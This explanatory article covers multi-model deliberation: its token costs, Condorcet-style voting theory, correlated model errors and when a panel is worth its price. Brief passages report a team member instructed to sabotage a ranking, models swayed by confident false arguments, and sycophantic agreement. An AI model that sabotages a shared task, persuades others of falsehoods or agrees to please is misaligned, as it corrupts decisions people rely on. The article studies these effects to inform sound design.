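# When several AI models should deliberate before a decision, and how to test whether it helps

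## What multi-model deliberation is and what it costs

In multi-model deliberation, two or more language models answer the same question, read one another's answers, and may then change their own before the system returns a joint answer. The models form a panel, whose members may come from different developers or be copies of one model. Research papers mostly call the procedure "multi-agent debate", although the members usually have no side to defend. Two alternatives use less computation: a single answer from one model and a simple vote. Deliberation can do worse than either, because members may abandon right answers as well as correct wrong ones after reading the others' responses.

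### One question, four ways of asking

The alternatives are easiest to tell apart on a single question. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a suitable one. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? The answer is 595 (175 diamonds, 140 rubies, 280 emeralds).

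The cheapest system makes one call, sending the question to one model and returning its answer. In the transcript that Du and colleagues print, one copy of GPT-3.5 set up the wrong equation, tried a few values and arrived at 225. Someone who had made only that call would have had no sign of the error.

A second system, called self-consistency, asks the same model the question several times and takes a vote, returning the most common final answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so five attempts at the sum will produce somewhat different workings. If three of the five reach 595, the slip that led to 225 doesn't affect the result. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so Du and colleagues left the vote out of their test on written biographies.

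The vote can also combine answers from different models, with one or more attempts from each, in the hope that models from different developers make different mistakes. Neither kind of vote protects against a shared error, meaning a wrong answer that most or all members give independently.

The fourth way is deliberation. In the printed transcript, a second copy of GPT-3.5 had answered 595, so a vote between the two would have been a tie. Each copy was then given the other's working. The first copy now used the correct number of rubies but kept part of its misreading of the emeralds, and its answer changed from 225 to 560. After another exchange it answered 595, as the second copy had throughout. Deliberation doesn't guarantee movement toward the correct answer. Du and colleagues also print exchanges in which the models agree on a wrong number and sound confident about it.

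### What happens in a round

Designs differ in detail, but most follow the same sequence.

1. Each member answers alone. At this point the system already holds everything it needs for a vote, so it could stop here and pay no more.
2. The software copies the members' answers, usually with their full reasoning, into a new prompt for each of the others. Some designs pass on only the latest answers, some the whole transcript, some a summary.
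3. Each member writes a new answer, keeping or changing its old one. The wording of the prompt matters here. Du and colleagues found that prompts which made the models more "stubborn" led to longer exchanges and better final answers.
4. The system repeats the exchange and revision for a fixed number of rounds, or until the members agree.
5. A final rule turns the last answers into one. In the version that Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested on 23 small models, that rule is a majority vote. Other designs hand the transcript to a further model, which acts as judge or moderator and gives the verdict.

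Papers generally count the independent answers as round one, so a "three-round debate" contains two exchanges.

### Two ideas that share a name

The practice of having models revise their answers after reading each other's goes back to Du and colleagues, who mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 over two rounds. On a hundred arithmetic expressions, a single copy got 67% right, a vote among copies got 69%, and copies that debated got 82%. Many papers followed up on this result. GPT-3.5 was weak at arithmetic, however, so the figures are more of historical interest than a guide to what a current system would gain.

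An older proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), has a different purpose, which is to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge need not know anything about passports beforehand. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as a conjecture that needs empirical testing. Their own experiment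 was small. Agents took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels.

The two proposals add computation at different stages. Irving and colleagues meant the contest for training, after which the system could answer without a debate. Du and colleagues' scheme requires a new exchange for every question. Evidence for one proposal doesn't transfer to the other, because a contest before a judge rewards an agent for holding its ground, while a panel that must agree may reward giving way.

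Companies now sell multi-model answers to the public. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, launched a feature called Model Council on 5 February 2026 for subscribers to its Max plan, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. The technology news site CIOL reports that Model Council sends a query to three models at the same time, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A separate model then reviews the three responses, resolves conflicts where it can, and writes one answer that marks where the three agreed and where they diverged. CIOL describes no step in which the three models read each other's responses and revise their own, so studies of deliberation provide little evidence about the product's accuracy. When the models disagree, the user has to decide what the disagreement means. In March 2026, Microsoft's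 *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026) announced a council for the Researcher tool in Copilot, along with a step called Critique that automatically checks and improves a draft.

### Where the money goes

Developers bill by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and they bill for text the model reads as well as text it writes. Deliberation raises both. The writing grows in the obvious way: a panel of *n* members over *r* rounds makes *n* × *r* calls, plus one if a judge closes the proceedings. The reading grows faster. In every round after the first, each member reads the answers of all the others, so if an answer runs to *L* tokens the panel reads

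*n* × (*n* − 1) × (*r* − 1) × *L*

tokens of its own members' text. This is the exchange term in the token count that *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025) sets out. As a rule of thumb, reading rises with the number of rounds times the square of the number of members, and Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, derive the same scaling.

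That formula assumes members see only the latest answers. If each prompt replays the whole transcript, including the member's own earlier answers, the count becomes *n*² × *L* × *r*(*r* − 1)/2, as Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, work out, and the rounds too enter as a square. With answers of 300 tokens, the two formulas give:

| Panel | Tokens written | Tokens read, latest answers only | Tokens read, whole transcript |
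|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, 3 rounds | 2,700 | 3,600 | 8,100 |
| 6 members, 3 rounds | 5,400 | 18,000 | 32,400 |
| 3 members, 6 rounds | 5,400 | 9,000 | 40,500 |

Both counts leave out the question itself, which most systems send again with every call.

Measurements confirm this arithmetic. Ferreira and colleagues compared a debate among three members over three rounds with a vote among nine samples, so that each method produced nine answers. The two methods generated almost the same amount of text, but the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because its prompts were roughly ten times as long. Yoa and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash used about 700 tokens on one competition mathematics problem in a single call, 5,200 in a vote of seven, and 11,800 in a debate among three members over two rounds.

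The context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once, also sets a hard limit on deliberation. In tests by Wu and colleagues, three members accumulated about 59,000 tokens over five rounds of school mathematics, more than their model's window allowed. Summarising the history cut that to 18,000. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer reach the limit sooner. When Ferreira and colleagues let three such members reason at length, third-round prompts reached 100,000 tokens or more, in a window of 131,072. When transcripts overflowed smaller windows, some members returned nothing in the final round.

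*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) gives a worked example of the price of a debate. It uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at Amazon's rate of $0.00022 per thousand tokens, on questions that come with about 2,000 tokens of background passages. The debate takes seven calls: two members each write an opening answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and a moderator gives the verdict.

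| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | about 2,000 | 9 | $0.00044 |
| Vote of three | 3 | about 6,000 | 26 | $0.00133 |
| Debate with moderator | 7 | about 14,000 | 518 | $0.00319 |

At ten thousand questions a day, the methods cost $4.42, $13.26 and $31.94. These figures use an estimate of 2,000 tokens read per call, which leaves out the members' rereading of each other's text. Even if each of the five later calls reread everything written, that would add only about 2,600 tokens and raise the price by less than a fifth. The dollar amounts will not apply to a larger model. The ratio between the highest and lowest costs, about seven, is more useful, though it also depends on the material. The most expensive method was the most accurate in only one of the four pairings of model and question set that Hu and colleagues tried.

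Studies appear to conflict on whether reading or writing accounts for most of the bill. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares repeated sampling with methods that revise a first answer, counts only the text that models write, because that measure depends least on the details of deployment. According to the paper, commercial prices would rank the methods in much the same order, since written tokens make up most of the bill. In the example from Hu and colleagues, reading accounts for nearly all of it. These findings can both be right, because a short puzzle with a long solution costs money mainly in the writing, while a contract or a patient's file costs money mainly in the reading, which is charged again for every call that includes the document. An estimate of the price of deliberation for a particular use should therefore start from the length of the case documents. Services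 that store a repeated prompt and charge less for its reuse would lower the reading part of the bill.

### Delay and the reader's time

The samples in a vote can all run at once, so with enough hardware a vote of sixteen takes little longer than its slowest sample, but rounds of deliberation must run one after another. Ferreira and colleagues timed jobs, most of them with 100 questions, on a workstation with two graphics cards. The jobs took an average of 5 minutes with one call per question, 12 minutes with a nine-sample vote, and 20 minutes with debate. The vote's samples had to share those two cards, so the gap between vote and debate would probably be wider on a commercial service with spare capacity.

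Human review can easily cost more than all of this. Irving and colleagues listed the judge's time as an obstacle and suggested training a model to predict the human verdict. The smallest panel in the first table writes 2,700 tokens, or about 2,000 words, which takes eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If the reviewer is paid $60 an hour, that reading costs $8, or 2,500 times the price of the seven-call debate above. Showing the reviewer only the joint answer avoids this cost but makes it much less likely that a person will notice a bad argument.

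### Help rate, hurt rate and net effect

Against these costs stands whatever deliberation does for the answers, and a single accuracy figure describes that poorly. Three quantities do better. The help rate is the share of cases in which deliberation turns a wrong answer into a right one. The hurt rate is the share in which it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The net effect is the help rate minus the hurt rate. All three need a named comparison method, since "wrong" means wrong under the method that the system would otherwise have used. An invented set of ten cases shows how much the choice matters:

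| Case | One call | Vote | Deliberation | Against one call | Against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | – | – |
| 2 | right | right | right | – | – |
| 3 | right | right | right | – | – |
| 4 | right | right | right | – | – |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | hurt | hurt |
| 6 | right | wrong | wrong | hurt | – |
| 7 | wrong | right | right | help | – |
| 8 | wrong | right | right | help | – |
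| 9 | wrong | wrong | right | help | help |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | – | – |

Compared with one call, deliberation helps in three of the ten cases and hurts in two. The help rate is 30% and the hurt rate 20%, so the net effect is 10 percentage points, which equals the rise in accuracy from six right answers to seven. Compared with the vote, deliberation helps once and hurts once, so it costs more for no net gain. The same cases can therefore be accurately reported as evidence for or against deliberation, depending on the baseline.

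The net effect always equals the difference in accuracy between the two methods, so it adds nothing to the accuracy figures. The separate rates matter when some errors are more serious than others. If the system now wrongly approves a large payment in case 5 but gets a small one right in case 9, the net effect is zero despite an overall loss.

Published rates also use different denominators. The definitions above divide by all cases, but some studies divide by only the wrong answers. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, report that panels of mixed models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities. Calculated this way, deliberation in the table corrects three of the four wrong single answers (75%) and makes two of the six right ones wrong (33%). Subtracting these percentages gives 42 points, which could be mistaken for the net effect but is more than four times the correct figure of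 10 points, or one case in ten.

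## What an exchange of arguments can add to a vote, and how it does harm

Whether an exchange of arguments is worthwhile depends on what it adds to a vote on the members' first answers and on how good that vote already is.

### What a vote can and cannot repair

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a calculation of how often a majority is right. If three advisers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Five such advisers would reach 94.2%, and accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. The effect reverses when each adviser is right less than 50% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right in 35.2% of cases.

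This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which covers questions with two possible answers. For questions with more options, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a large enough vote settles on the right answer as long as each member gives it more often than any other single answer, even if that is well under half the time.

The weak point is the assumption that members' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose that every member gets the same one question in ten wrong, and that on the other nine each member is independently right with probability 8/9. Each member still scores 80% overall. The majority of three now scores 86.9%, and no panel of any size can exceed 90%, because extra members only add wrong votes on the question they all miss. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, with two options, a panel's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a shared influence makes members more likely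 to be wrong than right as the panel grows. If shared influences only add noise, and members remain more likely to be right than wrong, a large vote still gives the right answer, though it needs more members.

Turning a correlation into an error rate requires some model of how errors are shared. In a common one, a member gets a case right when a hidden score is above zero, and the scores of any two members correlate at *ρ*. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the error rate that an unlimited panel would approach:

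Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) / √*ρ*)

Here *α* is the error rate of a single member and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) contains a proof. For members who are wrong 20% of the time, with *ρ* at 0.5, the limit is about 12%. In the formula, *ρ* is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is larger than the correlation between the errors (in this example, that would be about 0.3). Using a measured error correlation in its place therefore gives a limit that is too low.

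### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared errors. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Helm and 349 on HuggingFace's, and examines the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, the two models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They aren't correlation coefficients, although at least one later paper quotes them that way.

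Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after allowing for company and architecture. That is awkward for anyone who plans to combine the strongest models on the market. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the same problem among newer models, which acted as judges and decided which of two responses was better. On a benchmark called RewardBench, the errors of frontier models from different providers correlated at 0.42, against 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. Changing the provider bought almost no independence. Frontier models and open-weight models correlated at only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate, and the panel with the more independent errors did not always have the more accurate majority. (The invented trap questions above amount to an error correlation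 of 0.44, close to the figure for frontier judges.)

If the errors in *n* models' numerical estimates correlate at *r*, the average of those estimates is about as good as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities, and found a correlation of 0.591 between different models. Thirty answers were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answer keys, which could have produced such a correlation, barely changed the errors the models shared.

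A vote can even score lower than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of the questions some model had the right answer but was outvoted. An exchange of arguments might correct some of these cases, but not all, because with fifteen models some of the lone right answers will be lucky guesses that no argument supports.

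Changing the voting rule can improve decisions with less computation than deliberation. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes/no screening tasks. Its measure of loss fell from 60.25 to 52.50, with no exchange between the models, when the number of approvals required was based on how harmful each kind of error is instead of a simple majority.

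### Why another round may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also argue that deliberation cannot be expected to improve on the vote. Their argument uses a simplified model of how members respond to each other's answers, which is easiest to picture with urns. Three identical members each have an urn of ten balls, six marked with the right answer and four with a wrong one. A member answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so its belief in the right answer, meaning the probability that it will give that answer, is 60%. All three announce their answers at once. For each answer announced, including its own, each member then adds one ball marked with that answer to its urn.

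| Right answers among the three | Probability | Right balls afterwards | Belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9 of 13 | 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8 of 13 | 61.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7 of 13 | 53.8% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6 of 13 | 46.2% |

The beliefs in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. To see why, consider a member with belief *p*, whose urn of *S* balls holds *Sp* right ones. If each of the *N* answers it receives is right with probability *p*, they add *Np* right balls on average. The member's expected belief after the round is then (*Sp* + *Np*) / (*S* + *N*), which equals *p*. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity that may rise or fall on any one occasion but whose expected next value is its present value. The expected belief stays at 60% however many rounds the panel holds.

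The exchange doesn't improve the vote either. Before it, a majority vote of three members who are each right 60% of the time is right 64.8% of the time. After one round, the four rows of the table give 64.6%. Accuracy falls slightly because the exchange makes the members' beliefs rise and fall together, which creates some shared error.

The result assumes that the members start with the same beliefs, all hear one another, and update by counting answers. The reasons behind an answer therefore have no effect, and a right answer weighs as much as a wrong one. Choi and colleagues show that the property can fail if members hear only some of their peers. They say they did not study panels whose members speak in turn or read a summary.

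The assumption of equal weight fails when a member can recognise a valid argument. Suppose a sound argument leads listeners to add two balls for a right answer and only one for a wrong answer. In the example above, expected belief then rises from 60% to 64.4% in a single round. If wrong answers instead come with the more persuasive arguments and count double, it falls to 55.5%. Choi and colleagues simulated perfect recognition by freezing any member that produced the right answer, which no real system could do without knowing that answer. After five rounds, accuracy was higher than the vote's on six of their seven question sets.

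When members have different evidence, the assumption of identical beliefs fails, but that alone does not help the panel. Suppose one member has read a decisive document and gives the right answer a 90% probability, while the other two give it 50%. If members only count one another's answers, the two uninformed members become more confident in the right answer on average, and the informed one becomes less confident. Choi and colleagues prove that the panel's combined belief still does not change, provided that all members hear one another and hold urns of equal size. For the panel to gain, members have to do more than count answers. The informed member has to pass on what the document contains, and the others have to give that content more weight than a bare vote.

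In the experiments that Choi and colleagues ran, members' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over five rounds on most question sets, which fits the urn model's prediction of a martingale. On formal logic, however, the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell every round, from 49% to 40%. Under the theory, an average over 126 questions should not drift that far, and the fall looks more like the case in which wrong answers count double.

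### No new information, but perhaps a better use of it

A related argument comes from information theory. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. According to the data-processing inequality, processing a message cannot increase its mutual information with its source. For example, a summary of a report cannot contain more information about the events than the report does.

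*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies the inequality to debate among copies of one model. The members see the evidence once and write their first answers, and each later round depends only on the round before it. Under those conditions, the members' text can lose information about the evidence from round to round but cannot gain any. Using different models may slow the loss, but later rounds still cannot contain more information about the evidence than the first answers did.

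The conditions exclude many real systems. Most deliberation software sends the question again with every call, and if it also sends the case documents, the members can reread the evidence and the bound no longer applies. Shin's theorem concerns how far the reasoning rests on the evidence, and Shin does not argue that debate never improves accuracy. In tests on 300 scientific claims, one debate design kept 88% of the accuracy achieved without debate, while a score for how well the evidence supported each statement fell by 43%. A procedure that consulted the evidence again in every round brought that score back only to 98% of its level without debate.

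*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument about accuracy. Agents derive their messages to each other from context, so one agent with the whole context could write the same messages itself and reach the same decision. The single agent's lowest achievable error is therefore no higher than the group's.

The word "achievable" matters here because the proof compares readers who extract everything their material contains, which language models don't do. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, so a peer who announces that they are 89 and 97 adds no information in this technical sense. The announcement still helps a member that had failed to find them, and that member can confirm it with one multiplication. Likewise, one copy of the model solved the treasure-chest sum only after reading another's working. As Shin points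 out, the inequality also covers a single model that reasons at length before answering, and nobody concludes from this that long reasoning is useless for mathematics. The data-processing argument therefore rules out less about accuracy than it seems to. It does rule out a panel discovering a missing fact by discussion when none of its members has that fact and none can look it up.

### How panels lose right answers

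Arguments can move members toward the right answer or away from it, so experiments are needed to show which happens in practice. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten panels of three from GPT-4o-mini and two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some panels mixed models and others used copies of one model. Each panel answered 100 questions from each of three sets, in five repetitions, voting once on the initial answers and again after debate. On common-sense questions, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten panels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, it lowered the accuracy of seven, and the worst case, one Llama with two copies of Mistral, fell from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics, four panels lost accuracy and six gained.

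Wynn and colleagues then traced individual answers from round to round and found that members changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. But a model that starts with 80% right answers has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct, so it can show more losses than corrections even if it changes its wrong answers more readily. The lower scores after debate don't have this weakness, because that comparison uses the same panels and questions. All three models are old and weak by present standards, though, so the size of the losses may not carry over to newer ones.

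Several mechanisms can produce such losses, and one is persuasion. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one model calmly stated a true answer, another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion, and a model acting as judge often preferred the false one. The judge was outside the debate, but panel members read the same kind of text and face the same choice. A model can easily adopt a confident tone, so the tone is poor evidence that its answer is right.

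Members may also follow the majority. Wynn and colleagues cite work by Estornell and Liu in which members in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it was right. By itself, this does no harm compared with a vote, because the majority would have won anyway. Choi and colleagues improved their debates by making members keep, or sometimes adopt, the majority answer. But the panel loses any chance to do better than the vote, since that requires the minority to hold out when it is right and win the others over. The panel also ends up unanimous, which may make the answer look better supported than it did in the original split.

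Members may also agree because their training rewarded agreeableness. Developers train chat models on human ratings of their responses, and people tend to rate agreeable responses highly. Wynn and colleagues suggest that this training makes models too ready to agree with a peer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, which would require comparing the same models before and after that stage of training.

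The best-documented way that discussion does harm is through compromise between a member who knows the answer and members who don't. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested teams of four models on exercises that psychologists use with human teams. In one, the team imagines a crash landing on the moon and ranks fifteen items by their value for survival, and the ranking is scored against NASA's. The researchers gave one model the reasoning behind NASA's ranking and let the team talk for four rounds. The team's error was 79% larger than the informed member's own. It was 82% larger when the researchers told the team who the expert was, so a failure to recognise the expert doesn't explain the result. In a similar exercise about a yacht fire, the team's error was 56% larger than the expert's, and 59% larger when the team was told who the expert was.

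One transcript shows how this happened when a team discussed where to rank a portable heating unit. The expert refused to move it up the list, explaining that the team would be on the sunlit side of the moon and that spacesuits regulate temperature. Another member acknowledged the point but proposed eighth place as a compromise. In the moon exercise and a third exercise, about a student election, teams that made more such compromises did worse, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better. The yacht exercise showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance. Larger teams fell further short of their expert, and teams of eight did worse than teams of four.

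Averaging members' opinions can also limit the harm from bad advice. When Pappu and colleagues told one member of a team to sabotage the ranking, the team's result hardly suffered, apparently because the team diluted bad advice in the same way as good advice. Averaging is sensible when members know about equally much, but it fails when one of them knows far more.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five standard benchmarks. They report that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, but the "best member" here is whichever model happened to be right on each question, which nobody can know in advance. A more practical comparison is with the single model that scored highest on the whole benchmark. Teams scored between half a point and two points below that model on four benchmarks, which is well within chance for 100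 questions each, and 10.5 points below it on a set of competition mathematics problems. When the researchers told the team which member was strongest on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Without that information, a four-round discussion among four models did no better than asking the best of them once.

### When members say they agree

The studies so far suggest that models change their answers too readily, but *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), a study of newer models, found the opposite. Qian put 50 opinion questions on political and social issues to panels of two or three members. Some panels consisted of copies of one model, some of three models from the GPT-5.6 family, and some of models from different developers. At each turn, the software told the replying member to be friendly, neutral or hostile, and the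 member stated how much it agreed with the argument it was answering.

The tone of the instructions strongly affected what members said. Under friendly instructions, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement, depending on the panel, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile instructions. But Qian found that members' first and last positions were the same option in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. For two open-weight models, Qian could also read the probability the model assigned to the option it held, and a peer's objection shifted this by about three points or less. One of the two, Qwen3.8-27B, became slightly less likely to endorse its earlier reasoning but kept its conclusion.

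The study doesn't contradict the findings of Wynn and colleagues, because it doesn't measure the quality of answers, and questions of opinion have no right answer for members to abandon. The results may differ because newer models are harder to sway, or because models hold on to opinions more firmly than to answers about facts, but the two studies can't distinguish these explanations. A log full of agreement or fierce disagreement may reflect the wording of the prompt and be poor evidence of whether any member changed position. If members keep their first answers more than nine times in ten, the panel's decision can only rarely differ from a vote on those answers.

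### When an exchange can beat the vote

Both the theory and the experiments suggest that for deliberation to help, the members need to make different mistakes, so that when one is wrong another is likely to be right. The measurements above show that choosing models from different developers does little to guarantee this. It is better to run the candidate models on past cases and count how often they fail together. A much weaker member shouldn't be included just for its independence, because it may make the others' answers worse, as Mistral seems to have done in several of the panels that Wynn and colleagues tested.

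Giving members different evidence is a more direct way to make their errors differ. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, give every member a common set of documents and each member some documents of its own. In their model, if a share *s* of the evidence is common, and the common and private parts are equally noisy, the errors of two members correlate at *s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²). The correlation is 1 when all the evidence is common and 0.5 when half of it is. The formula understates the correlation because it attributes every error to the documents, and members would still share any misconceptions acquired in training. But the design gives members new information to share, provided that they exchange reasons as well as conclusions. It changes how much of the file bears on each member's answer, although the panel as a whole gets no evidence from outside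 the file. A forecasting trial by Li and colleagues favoured this arrangement. It makes most sense when the file is too long or too varied for one model to use well, since a model that could absorb all of it would not need a panel.

Finally, the members must be able to check an argument, or the best argument has no advantage over the most confident one. Pappu and colleagues cite a long line of research on human groups showing that, on problems with a right answer, a group does well when the member who has the answer can demonstrate it to the rest. Members can check a line of arithmetic, find a quotation in the contract, or run a program's tests, but they mostly can't check a prediction about how a competitor will react. Three copies of one model that read the same documents and discuss a matter of judgement meet none of these conditions, so the theory gives no reason to expect more from their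 discussion than from a vote.

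## Sorting decisions into classes and working out when deliberation pays

Even a panel that corrects more answers than it spoils may cost more than it saves. That depends on how much a wrong decision costs, which varies enormously between kinds of decisions.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that the present method, either one call or a vote, gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and that each wrong decision loses *L* dollars compared with the right one. The expected loss is then *eL* per case. Deliberation corrects a share *a* of all cases (the help rate) and spoils a share *b* (the hurt rate), so the error rate becomes *e* − *a* + *b*. It also adds a cost *c* to every case, which brings the expected total to (*e* − *a* + *b*)*L* + *c*. Subtracting this from *eL* gives the gain per case:

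(*a* − *b*)*L* − *c*

Deliberation pays when (*a* − *b*)*L* exceeds *c*. The cost *c* covers only what deliberation adds, including any staff time spent reading the transcript.

Dividing by *L* gives the break-even net effect, *c*/*L*. If deliberation adds $2 to the cost of a decision with $1,000 at stake, then in every 500 decisions it has to correct at least one more than it spoils.

The stakes, *L*, multiply the net effect of deliberation, so a larger *L* makes deliberation more valuable when that effect is positive and more harmful when it is negative. High stakes alone therefore do not justify deliberation. They lower the break-even point, so that a very small improvement is enough, but they also increase the harm from a very small deterioration.

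### An invented example: a firm that reviews contracts

A hypothetical firm uses one AI model to approve contracts or send them back, and is considering using a panel of models instead. All the figures below are invented.

| Class | Cases a year | *L* | *a* | *b* | *c* | Break-even net effect | Result per case | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine renewals | 10,000 | $200 | 2% | 2.5% | $0.50 | 0.25% | −$1.50 | −$15,000 |
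| Amended contracts | 400 | $20,000 | 6% | 3% | $25 | 0.125% | +$575 | +$230,000 |
| Irreversible commitments | 12 | $2 million | 4% | 6% | $500 | 0.025% | −$40,500 | −$486,000 |

The firm loses $271,000 a year if it deliberates on everything and gains $230,000 if it deliberates only on amended contracts. If it used a rule based on stakes alone, such as "deliberate on anything above $10,000", its deliberations would include the irreversible commitments and it would lose $256,000.

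The panel's cost matters much more in some classes than in others. For renewals, even a positive net effect of 0.2 points would save only $0.40 a case, less than the $0.50 the panel adds. For irreversible commitments, even a free panel would lose $40,000 a case. The firm should therefore monitor token costs on frequent, low-stakes decisions. On high-stakes decisions, whether the panel pays for itself depends almost entirely on whether its net effect is positive or negative.

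The firm would struggle to learn from experience whether the panel's net effect is positive or negative. A net effect of −2 points on twelve contracts a year means one additional wrong commitment about every four years, and nobody could trace that to the panel. A later section covers how many cases a firm needs to measure these rates. A negative effect on the largest contracts is quite plausible. If the firm already gives them to its best model with the fullest documents, most of the answers will be right before the panel deliberates, so it has few mistakes to correct and many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

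### Mistakes of unequal cost

The rule so far assumes that every mistake in a class costs the same, which rarely holds for screening decisions. A bank that stops a legitimate payment (a false alarm) usually loses much less than one that lets a fraudulent payment through (a miss). If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, deliberation pays when

(*a*₁ − *b*₁)*M* + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)*F* > *c*

where *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the shares of cases in which deliberation corrects and creates misses, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ are the same shares for false alarms.

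Suppose a miss costs a bank $5,000 and a false alarm costs it $50. Over 1,000 payments, a panel corrects 50 false alarms but creates 10 new ones, and corrects 5 misses but creates 10 new ones. The number of right decisions rises by 35. But the five additional misses cost $25,000 and the 40 fewer false alarms save only $2,000, so the bank loses $23 per payment before it pays for the panel.

Spending more computation on the same questions can also raise a single model's accuracy while lowering its utility. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,000 questions, each with its own cost of error, and a model should decline to answer half of them. When the MiMo V2.5 model reasoned before answering, it got 74% of the answerable questions right, up from 60%. But it correctly declined only 58% of the others, down from 82%, and its overall utility score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell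 from 0.75 to 0.69. Three other models also became more accurate on answerable questions and worse at declining the rest, but utility rose slightly for one and barely changed for the other two. These figures don't predict what a panel would do, because they come from single models and the costs were judged by other language models.

### Information that the decision-maker can ignore

The break-even rule is a simple case of an older idea. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard set out a theory in which the value of information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces how researchers extended this idea to computation. In 1968 James Matheson and, independently, I. J. Good proposed choosing computations by how much they could be expected to improve the decision. Stuart Russell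 and Eric Wefald later developed this into a method for controlling search in game-playing programs.

*The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) sets out Russell and Wefald's method. An agent starts with a default action, which it would take if it had to act now. The net value of a further computation is the improvement it brings to the chosen action, minus the loss from delaying that action. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest expected net value, and acts when no computation has a positive expected net value. In the paper's example, a chief executive about to carry out an unpopular policy, such as closing factories, can first run a simulation. If the simulation takes a week, the executive has to compare acting now with acting on its results a week later. For a panel, the improvement is (*a* − *b*)*L* and the loss from delay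 is part of *c*.

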